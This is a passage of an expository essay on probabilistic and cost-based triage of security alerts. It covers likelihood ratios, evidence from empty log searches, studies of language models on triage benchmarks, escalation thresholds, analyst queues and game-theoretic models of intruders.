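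A reviewer can also lose evidence by adjusting the benign hypothesis until it predicts whatever they have found. In Zlotnick's illustration, a large country has been threatening a small one, and an analyst has narrowed "no invasion" to "extreme pressure just short of invasion". Troop movements are then almost as likely under either hypothesis, so they hardly change the odds. In triage, the usual adjustment is to assume a careless administrator. Suppose that, at the invented firm, 60% of malicious tasks and 3% of benign ones run from a temporary folder, which gives the ratio of 20. That ratio already allows for careless administrators, because the 3% are the benign tasks that were set up carelessly in this way. The explanation deserves no further credit unless there is separate evidence that this administrator is careless.

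### Several reassuring details from one author

Whoever creates a task chooses its name, description and path, and an intruder who fakes one will probably fake the others. So when a task has an ordinary name, a sensible description and a path that resembles a Windows folder, the second and third details add little to the first as evidence that the task is benign.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measures how much evidence such repetition adds. In its artificial problems, two sources each give three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. A single report therefore changes the odds by a factor of about 1.9 (0.65 / 0.35). Three agreeing reports from one source change the odds by a factor of 6.4 if their errors are independent, about 2.2 if the correlation between the reports is 0.6, and about 1.9 if they are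 copies.

Telling models to count each source once helped some and harmed others. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna became more accurate on the same problems, although it rarely followed the rule exactly. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Shao and colleagues also told the models how closely the reports were related, whereas a triage model would have to work this out from what it knows about who can write to each field.

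### When a search finds nothing

Reviewers often close an alert because they searched for other signs of an intrusion and found none. An empty search is also evidence, and its likelihood ratio depends on how often the same search would find nothing during an attack.

Suppose that a working search of both machines' logs would find further suspicious traces in 90% of the invented firm's attacks and, by coincidence, in 5% of its benign cases. An empty result then has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11, and lowers the probability of malice in the rare class from 2.5% to 0.27%, which is still above the closing threshold. Now suppose that one search in five fails without warning and returns nothing. Empty results then occur in 28% of attacks, up from 10%, and in 96% of benign cases, up from 95%. The ratio rises to 0.29, and the probability falls only to 0.74%.

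According to research reviewed in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), silent failures of this kind are common, and agents tend to treat an empty response as data. A search can also be incomplete when it returns results. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), agents used a tool documented to return at most five items. When it returned five calendar events, the model treated them as the complete list and stopped searching.

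*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize when "not found" justifies answering "no". For example, one question asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The answer is "no" if the phrase is missing from a complete index of the conference's titles, but it remains unknown if the phrase is missing only from the top 20 results of a keyword search or from a complete index of the main track. With a plain prompt, three smaller models wrongly answered "no" in many of the cases where the evidence was incomplete (37.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, 40.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.0% for Gemma-4-12B).

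Stating the rule reduced these errors to 26.9%, 13.3% and 44.6%. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" by default lowered its error rate further, to 13.0%, but it then did not answer "no" in 30.6% of the cases with complete evidence. The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the evidence was partial. Log searches are often like this, because an empty result usually looks the same whether a machine had nothing to log or had stopped sending its logs.

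### The ALERT-BENCH study

Tsegai and colleagues observed how a model handles searches that return no results during triage. They built ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded logs from an attack scenario through a working log-search system. The model receives one alert, chooses its own searches, and then escalates or dismisses the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belong to the attack and 1,022 are benign.

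GPT-4.1 investigated every alert using five approaches, for a total of 6,235 investigations. The simplest approach, which allowed up to three searches before a verdict, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. ReAct, which lets each result guide the next search, and Self-Refine, in which the model reviews and revises its own decision, each missed about half. Taking a majority vote of three separate investigations missed 54.2%. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own verdict, missed the most, 70.2%, although it used more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest approach.

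Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had retrieved no new records. Rereading the same records can reveal a mistake in the first reading, but it provides no new evidence, so frequent reversals suggest that the model weighed the evidence inconsistently.

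The clearest pattern was that dismissals of attack alerts were more common when searches returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches were empty and 30.3% when at least one returned something. The figures were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for the simplest approach. The effect grew with the number of empty searches. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches was empty, but 11.9% after two empty ones. A second empty search is weak evidence if it repeats a mistake from the first, such as using the wrong machine name.

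Tsegai and colleagues' counts make it possible to estimate how much an empty result was worth. Across the five approaches there were 5,110 investigations of benign alerts and 1,125 of attack alerts. The model retrieved no records and dismissed the alert in 937 of the benign investigations and 211 of the attack investigations:

likelihood ratio = (211 / 1,125) / (937 / 5,110) = 18.8% / 18.3% ≈ 1.02

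Attacks made up 18.0% of all investigations and 18.4% of those the model dismissed after finding no records. Finding no records therefore provided almost no evidence about whether an alert was an attack. Most of these dismissals were still correct, but only because most alerts were benign.

These counts leave out investigations in which the model found nothing and escalated anyway. Every approach dismissed at least 80% of attack alerts when the model found nothing, so there can't have been more than about 264 such attack investigations in all. The model escalated few benign alerts under any circumstances. Allowing for both, the true ratio is between 0.9 and 1.3. At the invented firm, that would turn a 2.5% prior into a posterior between 2.3% and 3.2%. The pooled figure could still hide differences between the approaches.

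The study doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 gave empty results too much weight, because too low a prior or too high a threshold could have produced the same dismissals. The dismissal rate for benign alerts fits either explanation, since it was already so high that an empty result could hardly raise it. ReAct became more likely to dismiss alerts as empty results accumulated, which suggests that the results themselves influenced its decisions, although attacks that leave few records could also explain this, since they produce more empty searches. Under either explanation, the model should still have put the chance of attack near 18% after an uninformative search, which is far too high to close an alert under any ordinary weighing of missed attacks against unnecessary investigations. AIDA, the redesign that Tsegai and colleagues built in response, treats an empty result as a gap in the investigation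 unless something else explains the activity.

The scenario also bears little resemblance to administrative activity. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder probing a website by guessing directory names or scanning for weaknesses in WordPress, and only two involved privilege escalation. The largest benign group was successful mail logins. The model had no access to change records or maintenance schedules, so it could not confirm a benign explanation from outside the logs. Tsegai and colleagues say future versions could add this context. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may search better.

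A website probe may leave no trace beyond the web request that triggered the alert, so further searches would often find nothing whether or not it was an attack. An intruder who creates a task on another machine normally has to log in there first and run a program afterwards. Finding nothing suspicious in a search that covers both steps could have a likelihood ratio well below 1, but only if the reviewer has checked that both machines were recording those events at the time.

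## What missed intrusions and needless escalations cost

A reviewer who has estimated the probability that an alert is malicious still has to decide whether to escalate it. That decision depends on how much harm a missed intrusion or a needless escalation would do, and on whether anyone has time to look at the alert.

### Deriving the closing threshold

Suppose an alert has probability p of being malicious. Escalating it costs C in analyst time, whether or not it turns out to be an attack. Closing it costs nothing if it is benign, but if it is malicious the firm suffers a loss, L, that escalation would have avoided. On average:

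expected cost of escalating = C

expected cost of closing = p × L

Closing an alert is cheaper than escalating it when p × L is less than C, so p must be below C / L. At the invented firm, that threshold is $100 / $200,000, or 0.05%.

An alert in the firm's common class has a 0.01% chance of being malicious, so closing it costs $20 on average, less than the $100 cost of escalating it. The firm can close these alerts on their base rate alone. In the rare class, the chance is 2.5% and closing an alert costs $5,000 on average, so every alert should go to an analyst unless further evidence brings the probability down.

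One piece of evidence can reverse the decision in the common class. If 60% of malicious tasks and 3% of benign ones run from a temporary folder, a task that does so has about a 0.2% chance of being malicious, and closing it has an expected cost of about $400. Escalating only those tasks costs much less than closing or escalating the whole class.

| Invented firm, common class, per year | Alerts escalated | Attacks missed | Analyst time | Avoidable loss | Total |
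|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 0 | 30 | $0 | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Escalate tasks in temporary folders | about 9,000 | 12 | $0.9 million | $2.4 million | $3.3 million |
| Escalate everything | 300,000 | 0 | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a slightly different formula, dividing the cost of a false alarm by that cost plus the cost of a miss. They do this because they count analyst time as a cost only when the alert is benign. The two formulas give almost exactly the same result with the invented firm's figures.

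The cost ratio matters much more. Chowdhury and Tanvir assume that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which puts their threshold at 9.1%. With that threshold, the invented firm would close every alert in the rare class, saving $40,000 of analyst time and losing $2 million. Chowdhury and Tanvir also add a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts even below the threshold, but they define "highly uncertain" as a probability between 45% and 55%. Every such alert is already far above 9.1%, so the rule never changes a decision.

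### How much of a breach one escalation can avert

The average data breach cost $4.99 million, according to IBM (2026), based on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The average was $6.3 million in financial services. Using such a figure as the avoided loss would greatly exaggerate what a single escalation achieves, because IBM surveyed organisations that had been breached, and many intrusions never become breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* also attributes part of the 12% rise since the previous year to detection and escalation, and a firm would still pay some of those costs if it caught the intruder early.

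The avoided loss is the cost of a breach multiplied by the amount by which escalation lowers its probability:

L = breach cost × (chance of a breach if closed − chance of a breach if escalated)

If a breach costs $5 million, the invented firm's $200,000 figure implies that escalating a malicious alert lowers the chance of a breach by four percentage points, for example from 10% to 6%. If the firm used the full $5 million instead, its escalation threshold would fall to 0.002%, and it would escalate all 300,000 alerts in its common class. It would spend $30 million a year to avoid $6 million of losses.

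The chance of a breach after wrongly closing an alert can be low because other alerts may expose the same intrusion. In Tsegai and colleagues' ALERT-BENCH test, all 225 attack alerts come from one campaign. Even the approach that missed 70.2% of them escalated about 67, so an analyst would have had dozens of chances to notice the attacker. But nearly all of those alerts concerned someone probing a website. An intruder who already has an administrator's password might trigger just one alert, for a scheduled task, and closing it would remove the only chance to notice them.

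A team can't apply this discount to each alert separately. Suppose an intrusion triggers two alerts, and an analyst who saw either one would stop it. Closing either alert does no harm if the team escalates the other. But if a reviewer closes both, each time counting on the other alert to be escalated, no one stops the intrusion and the team incurs the whole loss. The loss avoided by escalating one alert therefore depends on the rule the team applies to the others.

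Escalation can also fail to stop an attack. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach at the US retailer Target, which went ahead despite alerts from a security vendor. Models of alert handling often omit this possibility. For example, *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) assumes that an attack will not achieve its main aims if someone investigates its alerts in time.

Intruders took an average of 48 minutes in 2024 to move from the first machine they compromised to another, according to the security company CrowdStrike's "breakout time" figure, cited in *From Hype to ROI*. Creating a task on a remote server is one way to make that move, so the intruder may already have broken out when the alert appears. Late escalation can still be worthwhile, because organisations took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, according to the 2025 IBM report that *CORTEX* cites. An analyst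 who reads the alert the next morning may still be able to protect the rest of the network, even if it is too late to protect that server.

### The price of an analyst's attention

*From Hype to ROI* also estimates the hourly cost of analysts, using US government wage data from May 2025 and adding 43% for benefits and other employment costs. This gives $59 for junior analysts, $78 for the middle tier and $101 for senior ones. It estimates that a low-severity alert takes 10 minutes, a medium one 30 and a high one 60, including documentation. Under its assumptions about who does the work, a low-severity alert costs about $11, a medium one $34 and a high one $83.

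The wage figures are much more reliable than the time estimates, which rest on the researchers' own experience and a review by senior practitioners. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), an older source, estimated that the average alert cost about $80. It assumed ten minutes of initial triage and, for half of alerts, two more hours of investigation, at $70 an hour. When a model does the initial triage, only the two-hour investigation counts, and it costs $140. The invented firm's $100 is between $80 and $140.

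Closing a common-class alert costs the invented firm $20 on average, so the firm should escalate these alerts only if an analyst can handle each one for less than that. At $34 per alert it should still close them, but at $11 it should escalate them all. A tool that cut the analyst's work from half an hour to ten minutes could therefore justify escalating many more alerts, even if they were no more suspicious than before.

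Missed attacks can also cancel out the savings from automating triage. In its simulations, *From Hype to ROI* assumes that someone detects and corrects every wrong answer a model gives, but it includes a formula for relaxing this assumption:

largest tolerable rate of undetected errors = net saving per day / average cost of one such error

If a triage model saved the invented firm $2,000 a day after running and set-up costs, the saving would disappear if the model caused one extra missed attack every 100 days.

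### When analysts have no time to spare

In practice, a team has a fixed number of analysts, so an alert that takes up their time keeps them from looking at something else. An escalation should therefore be measured by the value of the work it displaces, rather than by an analyst's wages, the measure used so far. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 systems for automated analysis and found that only one treated analysts' time as a parameter.

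Suppose the invented firm's analysts can investigate 5,000 of these alerts a year. They should start with all 400 in the rare class, then take 4,600 of the roughly 9,000 common-class tasks that run from temporary folders. Investigating each of those tasks is worth about $400, so analysts should replace one with another alert only if that alert is worth at least as much. This raises the closing threshold from 0.05% to 0.2%. An alert with a 0.1% chance of malice should therefore be escalated only if analysts have time to spare.

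The higher threshold makes the best use of the firm's analysts, but the firm has too few of them. About 4,400 tasks would go uninvestigated. Examining each one would be worth $400 and cost $100, so hiring enough people to examine them all would gain the firm about $1.3 million a year.

Real teams often have little spare capacity. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) simulates an alert centre using figures from earlier work with managers at the US Army Research Lab. Analysts spend 80% of their time on alerts, which is barely enough to keep up, and the queue normally contains 1,175 alerts. In an emergency, managers can use the other 20% of the analysts' time, help clear the backlog themselves or bring in on-call staff.

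A team this close to its limit is very sensitive to extra escalations. Its queue follows a standard model in which alerts arrive at random and each takes a fixed time to handle. For a single analyst:

average wait = handling time × u / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of the analyst's available time that the alerts take up. If each alert takes an hour and u is 90%, an alert waits 4.5 hours on average. Ten per cent more escalations raise u to 99% and the average wait to almost 50 hours. Every alert in the queue is then less likely to reach someone in time, including those that the team would have escalated anyway.

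### Does escalating more always miss less?

Lowering a triage model's escalation threshold can't raise the model's own miss rate if its probabilities stay the same, because it still escalates everything it did before, plus some additional alerts.

The claim fails when we compare models or approaches. We calculate from the scores Tsegai and colleagues report that the best-scoring of their five approaches escalated about 11% of alerts and missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Another approach escalated 14.0% of alerts but missed more of the attacks because it often escalated the wrong alerts. AIDA escalated 18.4% of alerts and missed only 3.1% of the attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the alerts in the sample, so only about a dozen of AIDA's escalations were needless.

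It can also fail for the team as a whole, because analysts may not recognise an escalated attack. Suppose the invented firm escalates its rare class and the tasks in temporary folders, about 9,400 alerts containing 28 attacks. If analysts recognise 90% of those attacks, they catch about 25. If the firm escalated all 300,400 alerts, its analysts would see all 40 attacks but would have to recognise at least 63% of them to do as well, which they might not manage with 32 times as many alerts to read.

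*RADAMS* (2021) offers a theoretical model of how this could happen. It multiplies the time an operator spends on an alert by their level of attention to give an "effective inspection time". If an alert needs 30 minutes of full attention and an overloaded operator gives it 40 minutes at half attention, the effective time is 20 minutes and the inspection remains incomplete. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines alert fatigue partly as a fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift, but the evidence it cites for this is analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports. The effect is plausible, and I expect it to be large at extreme alert volumes, but nobody seems to know how many extra escalations would cancel out the benefit.

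### Waiting for more evidence

A reviewer can look something up before closing or escalating an alert. This is worthwhile if the answer could change the decision and the lookup costs less than the mistakes it prevents. In the invented firm's common class, checking whether a task runs from a temporary folder reduces the yearly cost from $6.0 million to $3.3 million, saving about $9 for each of the 300,000 alerts. The firm should check every alert this way if the check costs less than $9. No investigation costing more than $20 per alert could pay for itself in this class, however conclusive, because closing an alert unexamined costs $20 on average.

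In the rare class, evidence can save analyst time instead. Escalating all 400 alerts costs $40,000 a year. If a model first spent $1 per alert looking for a confirmed change record, analysts would see about 29 alerts a year and the firm would miss one attack in ten years. The total cost would be about $23,300 a year, most of it the expected loss from the missed attack.

*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* reaches a related conclusion with a model of how organisms evolve to respond to cues. How far an organism should lean towards one response depends on the difference between the harm done by each of the two errors, while how much effort it should put into telling the cases apart depends on the sum. If both errors are very harmful, the harms might balance so that it should lean neither way, but a great deal of investigation would still be justified.

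Some evidence takes time to appear. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ogut, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan study how long a firm should wait before acting on a signal from an intrusion detector. They derive an optimal waiting time that takes future costs into account. Because it is often too complicated to implement, they also derive a "myopic" policy based only on near-term costs. In their simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than both a policy based on Bayes' rule and "m-strike" policies, under which the firm acts after a fixed number of signals. A related paper, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), compares waiting with adjusting the detector.

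Waiting gives an intruder time to do damage, so it suits only alerts that are probably harmless. If each hour of delay at the invented firm forfeits 5% of the avoided loss, an hour's wait costs p × $10,000 on average and can save at most the $100 escalation. Once p exceeds about 1%, an hour's wait costs more than it can save. A rare-class alert, at 2.5%, should therefore go straight to an analyst unless the missing evidence is available almost immediately. For a common-class task in a temporary folder, an hour's wait costs about $20 and is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-five chance of clearing the alert.

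### Should high stakes change what a reviewer believes?

In all of these calculations, the costs affect the decision but not the probability. Some philosophers have denied that costs and probabilities can be separated in this way. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. This became known as the argument from inductive risk.

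Rudner argued that scientists still have to make this value judgment when they report only a probability and let other people decide what to do with it, because stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the objection. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe will therefore give the wrong verdict for one of these uses, but a probability can inform both decisions. Jeffrey also denied that reporting a probability requires accepting a further hypothesis about it. He conceded that his view faced serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities.

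Jeffrey's position is better for triage because several decisions can depend on the same assessment. At the invented firm, a 0.2% chance of malice justifies $100 of an analyst's time. It doesn't justify automatically disconnecting a server if that would cost $5,000 in lost work, since the expected loss from leaving it connected is at most about $400. If a model reported 5% instead of 0.2% because missing an attack would be terrible, the analyst would still receive the alert, but the firm would also disconnect the server. This would count the cost of a miss twice, once in the model's probability and again in the firm's decision.

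Rudner's argument still applies to the decisions made before estimating the probability, such as which logs to search, which reference class to use and when to stop looking. These should all depend on how serious an error would be. But a reviewer who is unsure about an input doesn't have to settle on one value. In the invented firm's rare class, a confirmed change record justifies closing an alert if 1% of malicious tasks have such a record, but not if 2% do. A reviewer who thinks both rates are equally likely can use their average, 1.5%. This gives about a 0.04% chance that the task is malicious, which is low enough to close the alert without accepting either rate.

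Jeffrey also criticised the minimax rule, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. For the invented firm, the worst outcome of closing is a $200,000 loss and the worst outcome of escalating is a $100 expense, so minimax would escalate every alert regardless of its probability. Jeffrey objected that the rule treats nature as a malevolent opponent. (An intruder really is one, which makes the objection weaker in security, though it doesn't give the firm the $30 million a year that minimax would cost it.)

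Haselton and Buss (2000) argue in *Error Management Theory* that biased judgement can be useful. They start from the principle behind fire alarms, that when one error does more harm than the other, a system should lean towards the less harmful error, even if it then makes more mistakes overall. They propose that evolution gave people biases of this kind. In one of their studies, of 217 students, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated it at 3.96. Haselton and Buss interpret the difference as protective scepticism, since trusting an uncommitted partner would have harmed an ancestral woman more than doubting a committed one.

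*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies similar reasoning to defences such as pain and anxiety, which often respond to dangers that aren't there. In triage, the acceptable number of false alarms can be surprisingly high. At the invented firm's threshold, analysts would open 1,999 harmless alerts for every attack and still break even. But the same principle can also favour closing alerts. In the firm's common class, a miss costs about 2,000 times as much as a needless escalation, but benign tasks are about 10,000 times as common as malicious ones. Without further evidence, the cheapest policy is therefore to close every alert, so all the errors are misses.

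People can make one kind of error more often than the other without holding a distorted belief. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, separate biased behaviour, in which one kind of error outnumbers the other, from biased belief, which departs systematically from what the evidence supports. Someone who should act whenever the chance of success is at least 1%, and who knows it is exactly 2%, will always act and will be wrong 98% of the time, with perfectly accurate beliefs. McKay and Efferson also show that a stronger tendency to avoid the more serious error could come from a higher estimate of the danger, a higher estimate of the harm the error would do, or greater confidence that one error is worse than the other at all, so behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken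 choices under asymmetric error costs*, found in a model and an experiment that when one error is more serious than the other, people make fewer of the more serious errors and more of the less serious ones. In their model, a bias in belief often had little effect on behaviour unless it was strong.

A distorted belief can improve decisions when the decision-maker can't use accurate beliefs properly. At the invented firm, a model with a fixed 50% threshold would have to overstate the odds of malice by a factor of about 2,000 to escalate the right alerts. Training that rewards cautious verdicts could teach it to do so without anyone choosing that factor. The alerts would reach the right people, but the probabilities would be useless for deciding which alerts to read first, whether to disconnect a server or how common attacks really are. Changing the threshold instead avoids these problems.

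## How attackers' choices change the odds

Intruders can change the base rate of attacks in each class of alert, which the calculations so far treat as a fixed number that a firm can count. Adversarial selection raises the rate in classes that defenders habitually excuse and lowers it in others. Intruders can also respond to a team's policy for closing alerts, attacking more when the team closes a class of alerts and less when it escalates them.

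When attackers choose how to distribute a fixed number of attacks, arithmetic limits how much their choices can change the odds. But attackers can also respond to the firm's policy by launching more or fewer attacks, so the base rate depends on the rule that the firm derived from it.

### How often intruders use built-in tools

Intruders favour the tools that administrators use. The security vendor Bitdefender analysed 700,000 security incidents and found that 84% of major attacks used such tools, a practice called living off the land (The Hacker News, 2025). The article also quotes the leader of the BlackBasta ransomware group telling others, "If we use standard utilities, we won't be detected." Bitdefender sells a product that blocks these tools, so it has an interest in the finding.

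Other vendors report the same tendency with different measures. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reviews 661 cases that the company's responders handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers used Windows' remote desktop feature inside the victim's network in 66% of these cases, and abuse of Microsoft's own programs rose by 19% in a year. But attackers still bring their own tools, and use of Impacket, a Python-based attack toolkit, rose by 83%. In CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020 according to its *Executive Summary* (2026). That category is wider than living off the land because it includes intruders who log in to online services with stolen passwords.

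Attackers' use of legitimate tools isn't new. In 2021 Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, in *Survivalism*, examined behavior records for some 16 million Windows software samples, nearly all of them malicious. On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware samples used a built-in or other legitimate tool, compared with 26.26% of samples from state-sponsored and similar groups and 2.05% of benign samples. Such use was therefore about 4.6 times as common among ordinary malware as among benign programs. This ratio doesn't apply to administrators, who run these tools routinely.

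A reviewer needs the base rate, which is the share of legitimate tool use that is part of an attack, and none of these figures measures it. Bitdefender's 84% is the share of major attacks that use legitimate tools. A reviewer who mistook it for the base rate would treat nearly every administrator's use of these tools as an attack.

High use doesn't prove that attackers choose these tools for their innocent appearance either, since the tools also save them the work of writing their own. The BlackBasta leader's remark is better evidence of that motive, and so, modestly, is the timing of attacks. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, when fewer people are watching. Sophos counts business hours as 8am to 6pm on weekdays, which is 30% of the week, so attackers who ignored the clock would still launch 70% of attacks outside them. Per hour, attackers were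 about three times as likely to strike outside business hours as during them.

### How far selection can raise a base rate

Suppose that attackers cause A alerts a year, and that all of them move into the class that defenders trust most. If this class has N benign alerts a year, then:

highest base rate that selection can produce = A / (A + N)

The invented firm has 40 malicious alerts a year, 30 in the common class and ten in the rare one.

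| Invented firm | Benign alerts a year (N) | Base rate now | Base rate if all 40 attack alerts enter | Attack alerts needed to reach the 0.05% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common class | 299,970 | 0.01% | 0.013% | 150 |
| Rare class | 390 | 2.5% | 9.3% | 0.2 |

Selection alone doesn't change the firm's decision in either class. In the common class, the base rate rises by a third but is still only about a quarter of the closing threshold. Closing an alert would cost $27 on average, up from $20, while escalating it would still cost $100. In the rare class, the base rate could nearly quadruple, but the firm already escalates those alerts.

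If intruders imitate administrators perfectly, a reviewer can't tell them apart. The evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the reviewer with the base rate rather than even odds. To make the odds even in the common class, attackers would have to cause 299,970 alerts a year. A reviewer who assumed even odds there would overstate the risk by a factor of 3,750, and the firm would spend $30 million a year to avoid at most $8 million of losses.

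The same arithmetic limits how misleading a reassuring detail can become. If 95% of benign tasks have a plausible description, then even if every malicious task has one too, the likelihood ratio is only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Seeing a plausible description therefore raises the odds that the task is malicious by at most about 5%.

Incriminating details are more vulnerable, because intruders can stop producing them. Escalating only the common-class tasks that run from temporary folders saved the invented firm $2.7 million a year by catching 18 of 30 attacks. If intruders learned of the rule and used other folders, the firm would still pay $0.9 million to inspect about 9,000 benign tasks but would catch none of the attacks. Its total cost would be $6.9 million, compared with $6.0 million if it closed everything.

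### What the limit takes for granted

Calculating the limit depends above all on knowing A, which is hard to measure from a firm's records. N is much easier. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, by Tong and colleagues, estimates the usual volume of benign alerts from past logs and argues that any attacks hidden in those logs are too few to matter. This assumption is reasonable for N, but the same hidden attacks could make up most of A. If the invented firm's 40 attack alerts were only the ones it had found, selection would lift the common class to the threshold only if the firm had missed 73% of all its attack alerts.

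Even an accurate count of intrusions wouldn't determine A, because A is a count of alerts. One intruder with a script can create a hundred scheduled tasks. If those tasks trigger a hundred alerts, the base rate rises, but each escalation prevents less harm, because escalating any one of the hundred might expose the intruder.

The number of benign alerts in a class, N, can also change. If the invented firm reorganised its software deployment and needed only a tenth as many tasks, 40 attack alerts would give the common class a base rate of about 0.13%, well above the threshold. Dividing a class into smaller ones also lowers N for each. Reviewers who can see which server a task runs on should apply the limit to that server's alerts, because 40 attacks alongside 500 similar benign tasks would be 7.4% of the total. An intruder who knew this would spread the attacks across servers or hide them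 where benign tasks are most numerous.

The limit also applies only to the probability of an attack, not to the harm it does, which may be greater in a trusted class. A deployment account can often install software on every machine in a company. If misuse of that account raised the invented firm's average avoidable loss from $200,000 to $1 million, the closing threshold for the common class would fall to 0.01%. A base rate of 0.013% would then justify escalating every alert.

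Finally, the calculation holds A constant whatever the firm does. If intruders learned that the firm closed every alert from its deployment account, more of them might try to steal that account's password. An extra 110 attack alerts a year would bring the common class up to the threshold. Whether attacks would increase that much depends on what intruders gain, what they risk and what they know.

### The inspection game

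The simplest model of this response is the inspection game, which van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) solve for an employer and a worker in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*. The employer decides whether to pay for an inspection and the worker decides whether to shirk, and neither sees the other's choice first. A worker caught shirking loses the wage.

In triage, the worker's counterpart is an intruder who could turn any of the alerts in a class into an attack. Suppose an attack on the invented firm earns the intruder $50,000 if the firm closes the alert, and costs the intruder $150,000 in lost access and equipment if the firm escalates it.

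| Invented firm | Intruder attacks | Intruder refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Firm escalates | Firm pays $100; intruder loses $150,000 | Firm pays $100; intruder gains nothing |
| Firm closes | Firm loses $200,000; intruder gains $50,000 | Neither gains or loses |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the firm escalates every alert, the intruder stops attacking. Escalating is then wasted effort, so the firm would do better to close every alert. But then the intruder attacks again, and the firm goes back to escalating. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both sides choose at random with particular probabilities.

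Each side's probability has to leave the other side with no preference between its two options. Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack. The firm has no preference between escalating and closing when they cost the same:

$100 = p × $200,000, so p = 0.05%

This attack rate is the closing threshold. If attacks were more common, the firm would escalate every alert and the intruder would stop attacking. If they were less common, the firm would close every alert and the intruder would attack more often.

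Now let q be the probability that the firm escalates an alert. The intruder has no preference between attacking and refraining when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − q) × $50,000 = q × $150,000, so q = 25%

In equilibrium, the attack rate depends only on the firm's costs, and the escalation rate depends only on the intruder's. If a better tool cut the cost of an escalation from $100 to $34, the attack rate would fall to 0.017%, but the firm would still escalate a quarter of the alerts. If attacks became more profitable, the firm would escalate more often, and the attack rate would stay the same.

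The escalated quarter must also be unpredictable. A firm that always escalated tasks on the same quarter of its servers would escalate the right share on average, but an intruder who discovered the pattern would use the other servers and never be caught. This is the theoretical case for randomly auditing alerts that a team would otherwise close.

### What a firm gains by committing itself

Van Binsbergen and Marx note that the employer does better by choosing an inspection rate first and letting the worker see it. Inspecting slightly more often than in equilibrium makes shirking unprofitable, so the worker never shirks.

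At the invented firm, a class of 400 alerts a year with the equilibrium attack rate of 0.05% contains one attack every five years on average. The firm spends $10,000 a year escalating a quarter of the alerts and loses an average of $30,000 a year to attacks whose alerts it closes, for a total of $40,000. If it could commit to escalating slightly more than a quarter, and the intruder believed it, there would be no attacks and the total would be just over $10,000.

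The commitment is hard to keep because analysts would open about a hundred alerts a year and find nothing, and the records would show a base rate of zero. A team that closes every alert below the threshold would then close the whole class, and the attacks would return. The threshold rule counts the loss that an escalation avoids in that one case, but not the attacks it deters. A run of harmless alerts in a class that a team regularly escalates is therefore a weaker reason to close the class than it would be if attackers didn't respond to what the team does.

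The argument assumes the intruder has something to lose. A worker can be fired, but a criminal in another country may lose only a stolen password. If being caught cost the intruder $5,000 instead of $150,000, the firm would have to escalate 91% of alerts to deter an attack. Against such intruders, escalation is useful mainly for finding and stopping attacks.

The game also assumes that intruders can attack often enough to reach the equilibrium rate. At the invented firm, 0.2 attack alerts a year would be enough in the rare class, but 40 a year would not be enough in the common class, so the firm has no reason to randomise there. It closes every common-class alert that has no further evidence against it, intruders attack as often as they can, and the base rate stays at or below 0.013%. This changes only if closing those alerts attracts enough new attacks.

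### The least favourable prior

A firm that knows little about its attackers might prefer to prepare for the worst. In minimax theory, which supplies the rule that Jeffrey criticised, this means assuming that an opponent chooses the base rate. The opponent picks the rate that gives the reviewer the worst results, even when the reviewer knows the rate and makes the best possible decisions. This rate is called the least favourable prior.

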